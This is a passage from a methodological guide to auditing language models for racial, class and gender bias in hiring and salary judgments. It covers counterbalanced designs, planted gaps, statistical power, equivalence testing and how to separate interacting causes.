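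The model then gives yes-or-no decisions on the same applications and ranks some of them in groups of four. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares 0–100 scores with shortlisting decisions and finds no significant link between surname category and either outcome, although individual scores sometimes differed sharply. It recommends validating the model and the decision rule together for each job.

Finally, auditors need rules for coding the answers, including numerical ones. If the model writes comments, the auditor replaces names, pronouns and societies with neutral placeholders before coders rate them. Keita and colleagues accepted a salary only if the answer gave one clear amount or range, but about one in nine of Llama's answers in the senior-expert role gave a number followed by an explanation that was cut off. They reported that the effect of a male name, title and pronouns was $1,731 when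 they accepted those numbers and $2,335 when they used only the résumés whose answers all met the original rule.

They also tested their analysis of written recommendations by copying each male version's text into the matching female version. Because the texts were then identical, the measured gender gap should have been exactly zero, and it was. This check takes little effort and can reveal whether the analysis itself creates a gap.

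### Rotating order and quality

Rankings are harder to audit because applicants differ in quality and one of them has to be listed first. A Latin square, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column, can balance the order. If the rows are prompts and the columns are list positions, each group appears in each position once.

Quality needs a second square laid over the first, and the two must fit together. If the auditor simply moves the groups and the quality levels along by one place in each prompt, the same group always gets the weakest application. In a Graeco-Latin square, every combination of group and quality occurs exactly once:

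| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black, weak | Asian, fair | White, good | Hispanic, strong |
| 2 | White, fair | Hispanic, weak | Black, strong | Asian, good |
| 3 | Asian, strong | Black, good | Hispanic, fair | White, weak |
| 4 | Hispanic, good | White, strong | Asian, weak | Black, fair |

Each group appears once in each position and once at each quality level. Any fixed bonus for a position or quality level therefore cancels out when the auditor compares the groups' averages, as with Lukk's rotated stories.

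In these four prompts, Black and white applicants are never next to each other, and neither are Asian and Hispanic applicants. No four-by-four square of this type can place every pair of groups side by side equally often. If neighbours affect each other's ranks, the auditor needs more squares with the columns in a different order.

The cancellation also assumes that the effects simply add up. If the model penalises only strong Black applicants, the average over the square will understate that penalty, so the auditor should use many squares and report each quality level separately. *Hyper-Graeco-Latin square designs*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, says that every factor in such a square must have the same number of levels, and advises randomising the order of the trials.

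### Matching causes to tests

| Possible cause | Manipulation that isolates it | Result if it is responsible | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Class-matched names, and separately a society membership | Both cues produce a gap in the same direction | The two cues may share another association, such as politics |
| Class | Higher-class and lower-class names within each race | Scores follow class within each race, and matching on class shrinks the racial gap | Whether class assumptions prompted by race count as racial bias |
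| Rare names | Common and rare names within each race | Rare names score differently in both races | Rare names may also seem foreign |
| Any change of wording | Same-race name swaps and matched paraphrases | Harmless edits shift the average as much as the group cue does | A paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly |
| List order | Every group in every position | The gap reverses when the order does, and averages zero | A strong effect of position can hide a weak preference |
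| Response format | Scores, decisions and rankings of the same applications | The gap appears in only some formats | The formats may measure different judgments |
| A few unusual names | Many names, leaving out one at a time | The gap depends on one or two names | Why those names differ |
| Strength of the applications | Several quality levels, analysed separately | The gap changes size or direction with quality | Whether the model has a different bar for each group or responds less to one group's qualifications |
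| Coders' expectations | The same answers coded with the group hidden and shown | The gap appears only when coders can see the group | Coders may share a mistaken standard |
| Researchers' choices | A preregistered repeat with new names and applications | The gap shrinks or disappears in the repeat | The registered tests may themselves be one-sided |

Several rows can apply to the same gap. A null result does not rule out a cause if the test was too small or the model did not detect the cue.

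### When the audit finds no gap

An audit may find nothing because the model treats the groups alike or because the audit was too weak. One check is a planted disparity, a gap of known size that the auditor inserts to see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their medical triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
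| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimate of 0.08 is close to the planted 0.10, but its interval includes zero. An auditor who didn't know about the planted gap would have reported no significant difference. The analysis could reliably find gaps of 0.25 or more, but not the small ones that were in dispute.

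Adding an artificial gap to the recorded answers tests only the statistical analysis and cannot show whether the model noticed the names. To test the whole process, the auditor can run a version of the audit that instructs the model to deduct two points for certain names, and check that the gap appears in the results.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that an audit would have a good chance, usually 80 percent, of finding statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the standard approximation:

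minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5 percent level, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance of detection. With the same variation as in the earlier essay example (0.5 points between names, 5 between runs, and 1 in the racial gap from one application to another), the scoring audit has a standard error of about 0.15 points. It has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.43 points.

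Pairing the applications greatly improves precision. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports that impact ratios, unlike paired comparisons, were too imprecise to support strong conclusions about Gaebler and colleagues' teaching applications.

A result that is not significant means only that the data are compatible with no gap. To conclude that the gap is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The usual version requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie between the negative and positive margins. It uses 90 percent because it combines two one-sided tests, one for each margin, at the 5 percent level. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results for Black applicants show the difference:

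| Test | Estimated gap | 95 percent confidence interval | Margin | Far end of 90 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, original sample | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 | 0.067 | 0.174 | Inconclusive |
| Ranking, enlarged sample | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 | 0.067 | 0.052 | Smaller than the margin |
| Rating | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 | 0.090 | 0.084 | Smaller than the margin, though perhaps not zero |

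Neither ranking result is statistically significant, but only the enlarged sample rules out a gap as large as the margin. The rating gap is significant before correction for multiple tests but smaller than its margin, so a detectable gap can still be small.

The conclusions a test supports depend on where its margin comes from. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the effect sizes Lukk had published for requests for aid. Their tests therefore show that effects of those sizes did not recur in hiring, but not that a rating gap of 0.084 points would be harmless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* makes the related point that researchers who calculate the smallest margin their data would satisfy have ruled out larger effects, but have not shown that effects within that margin are too small to matter.

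Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, turn this reasoning into a rule for auditing insurance prices. A company passes if the whole interval lies inside the margins and fails if it lies entirely outside them. Any other result counts as insufficient information. To pass, a company has to collect enough data to show that its gap is small, whereas under an ordinary significance test it could pass by submitting too little.

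With a margin of half a point, an unbiased model would pass the scoring audit about 89 percent of the time, but a model with a true gap of 0.3 points, which is also within the margin, would pass only about 37 percent. In the Chilean surname experiment, Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by 0.095 standard deviations, a nominally significant difference just inside the margin of 0.10. But the interval extended beyond the margin, so the experiment could not establish whether the model's true preference was within it.

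### Three results from the same three-point gap

In the invented results below, three different models produced the three-point gap in the quick test. Unless labeled otherwise, the figures are the Black average minus the white average. In the main audit, which scores each application alone, their margin of error is about a third of a point or less.

| Comparison | Discrimination | Class signal | List order |
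|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test, white application first | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Quick test, Black application first | −3.0 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Scored alone, names from the quick test | −2.9 | −3.1 | +0.1 |
| Scored alone, names matched on class | −2.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Society membership | −2.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Higher-class minus lower-class names | +0.3 | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| One set of white names minus another | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
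| Reworded line minus original | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The pattern indicates **discrimination** when the penalty persists after the auditor changes the order, matches applications on class, and signals race through societies instead of names, while harmless edits barely change the score. The auditor can then report that the model scored these applications lower when they signalled a Black applicant, and that class, order and general sensitivity to wording do not explain the difference. With the cutoff in the example, a penalty of 2.7 points would lower the pass rate from 50 to about 41 percent. The auditor cannot extend the finding to other jobs or models, or say how the model came to have the preference, which would take other evidence, such as an intervention on its internal representations.

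**Class signal.** Applicants of both races lose four points when their names suggest a lower class. If 85 percent of the Black names in the quick test suggested a lower class and 10 percent of the white names did, this penalty alone would produce the three-point gap. The auditor may report a class penalty and a racial gap that was smaller than the half-point margin when class was held equal. Reporting that race made no difference to applicants would be wrong, because those with the distinctively Black names in the quick test still lose about three points. The auditor should report both gaps and let readers decide whether to call the three-point gap racial bias.

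**List order.** The model adds three points to whichever application comes first. The auditor can report that this effect produced the apparent racial gap in the quick test, and that the audit found no racial gap larger than the margin when the model scored applications alone. The employer still has a problem if it scores applicants in pairs. An alphabetical list, for example, would give the extra points to Becker over Washington every time, and surnames are not evenly distributed between groups.

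A wording effect would produce a similar gap. Suppose only the Black version in the quick test had included an extra line about a society, and any extra line lowered the score by three points. The gap would disappear if both versions had an extra line of the same length, and adding an irrelevant line under a white name would lower the score by the same three points.

### Costs and limits

The scoring audit needs about 48,000 prompts for one model: 16,000 scores and 16,000 yes-or-no decisions for the names, 8,000 for the societies, and 4,000 each for paraphrases and rankings. That is more than Vohra and Ravikiran sent to their five models in total. An auditor with less money could drop the yes-or-no decisions if the employer never uses them, but using fewer names would weaken the audit too much to justify the savings.

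When a company does not release its model's probabilities, the auditor can estimate the probability of a yes by running the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature above zero. If the true probability is 50 percent, the standard error after 100 runs is still about five percentage points. Asking for scores from 0 to 100 reveals small changes with fewer runs, unless the model gives nearly everyone a round number such as 80 or 85.

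The usual standard errors can also be wrong when a model always gives the same score to the same application. Huang and Hooker point out that the errors in a regression then come from the regression's poor fit to the pricing formula, not from random variation. In their data on car insurance quotes, the usual standard errors were wrong by a factor of up to 2.6, sometimes too large and sometimes too small. In the scoring audit, the auditor can avoid this by redrawing the names and applications at random and recalculating the gap each time.

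Companies also update and withdraw models. Keita and colleagues' follow-up covers only four of their five models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then. Huang and Hooker advise sending all requests within a short period, recording the time and model version, and storing the data with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes to the data. It also helps to send the requests for all groups in random order. If the auditor submits all the white names on Monday and all the Black names on Friday, the effect of a model update on Wednesday could look like a racial gap.

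Even a careful prompt may not resemble real use. Morehouse and colleagues suggest using records of actual conversations to learn what people ask models to do. But their category of realistic tests includes one that tells the model to return only a score from 1 to 100, which resembles automated screening much more than a recruiter's conversation with a chatbot. They hypothesize, and leave for others to test, that tests at the same level will agree with each other more than tests at different levels. This would help auditors judge how far a result generalizes.

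The hardest limit is that causes can interact. Keita and colleagues separated the effect of a résumé's header (name, title and pronouns) from that of its descriptive words by testing all four combinations. Let S(M, f) be the average salary estimate for a male header with female-coded words, and define the other three in the same way. Then

S(M, m) − S(F, f) = ½[S(M, m) − S(F, m) + S(M, f) − S(F, f)] + ½[S(M, m) − S(M, f) + S(F, m) − S(F, f)]

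The first half of the right-hand side is the header's effect, averaged over both sets of words. The second half is the words' effect, averaged over both headers. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, the header accounted for about 32 percent of the gap for Mistral, 36 percent for Llama and 59 percent for DeepSeek.

The two effects always add up to the total gap, but their shares of it can be misleading. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimated effect of a male header was −0.41 percent of salary and that of male-coded words was +1.03 percent, for a total of +0.62 percent. The header's share of the gap would then be about −66 percent, which means little, especially since the header's effect was not statistically significant.

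Shares can also mislead when every effect has the same sign. Suppose a model gives applications an average score of 77 when they have both a Black name and a working-class address, and 80 in the other three combinations. The formula assigns 1.5 points to the name and 1.5 to the address, yet changing either would remove all three points of the penalty. An auditor should report all four averages in such a case, because saying that race explains half the gap would suggest that hiding the name leaves the other half in place.
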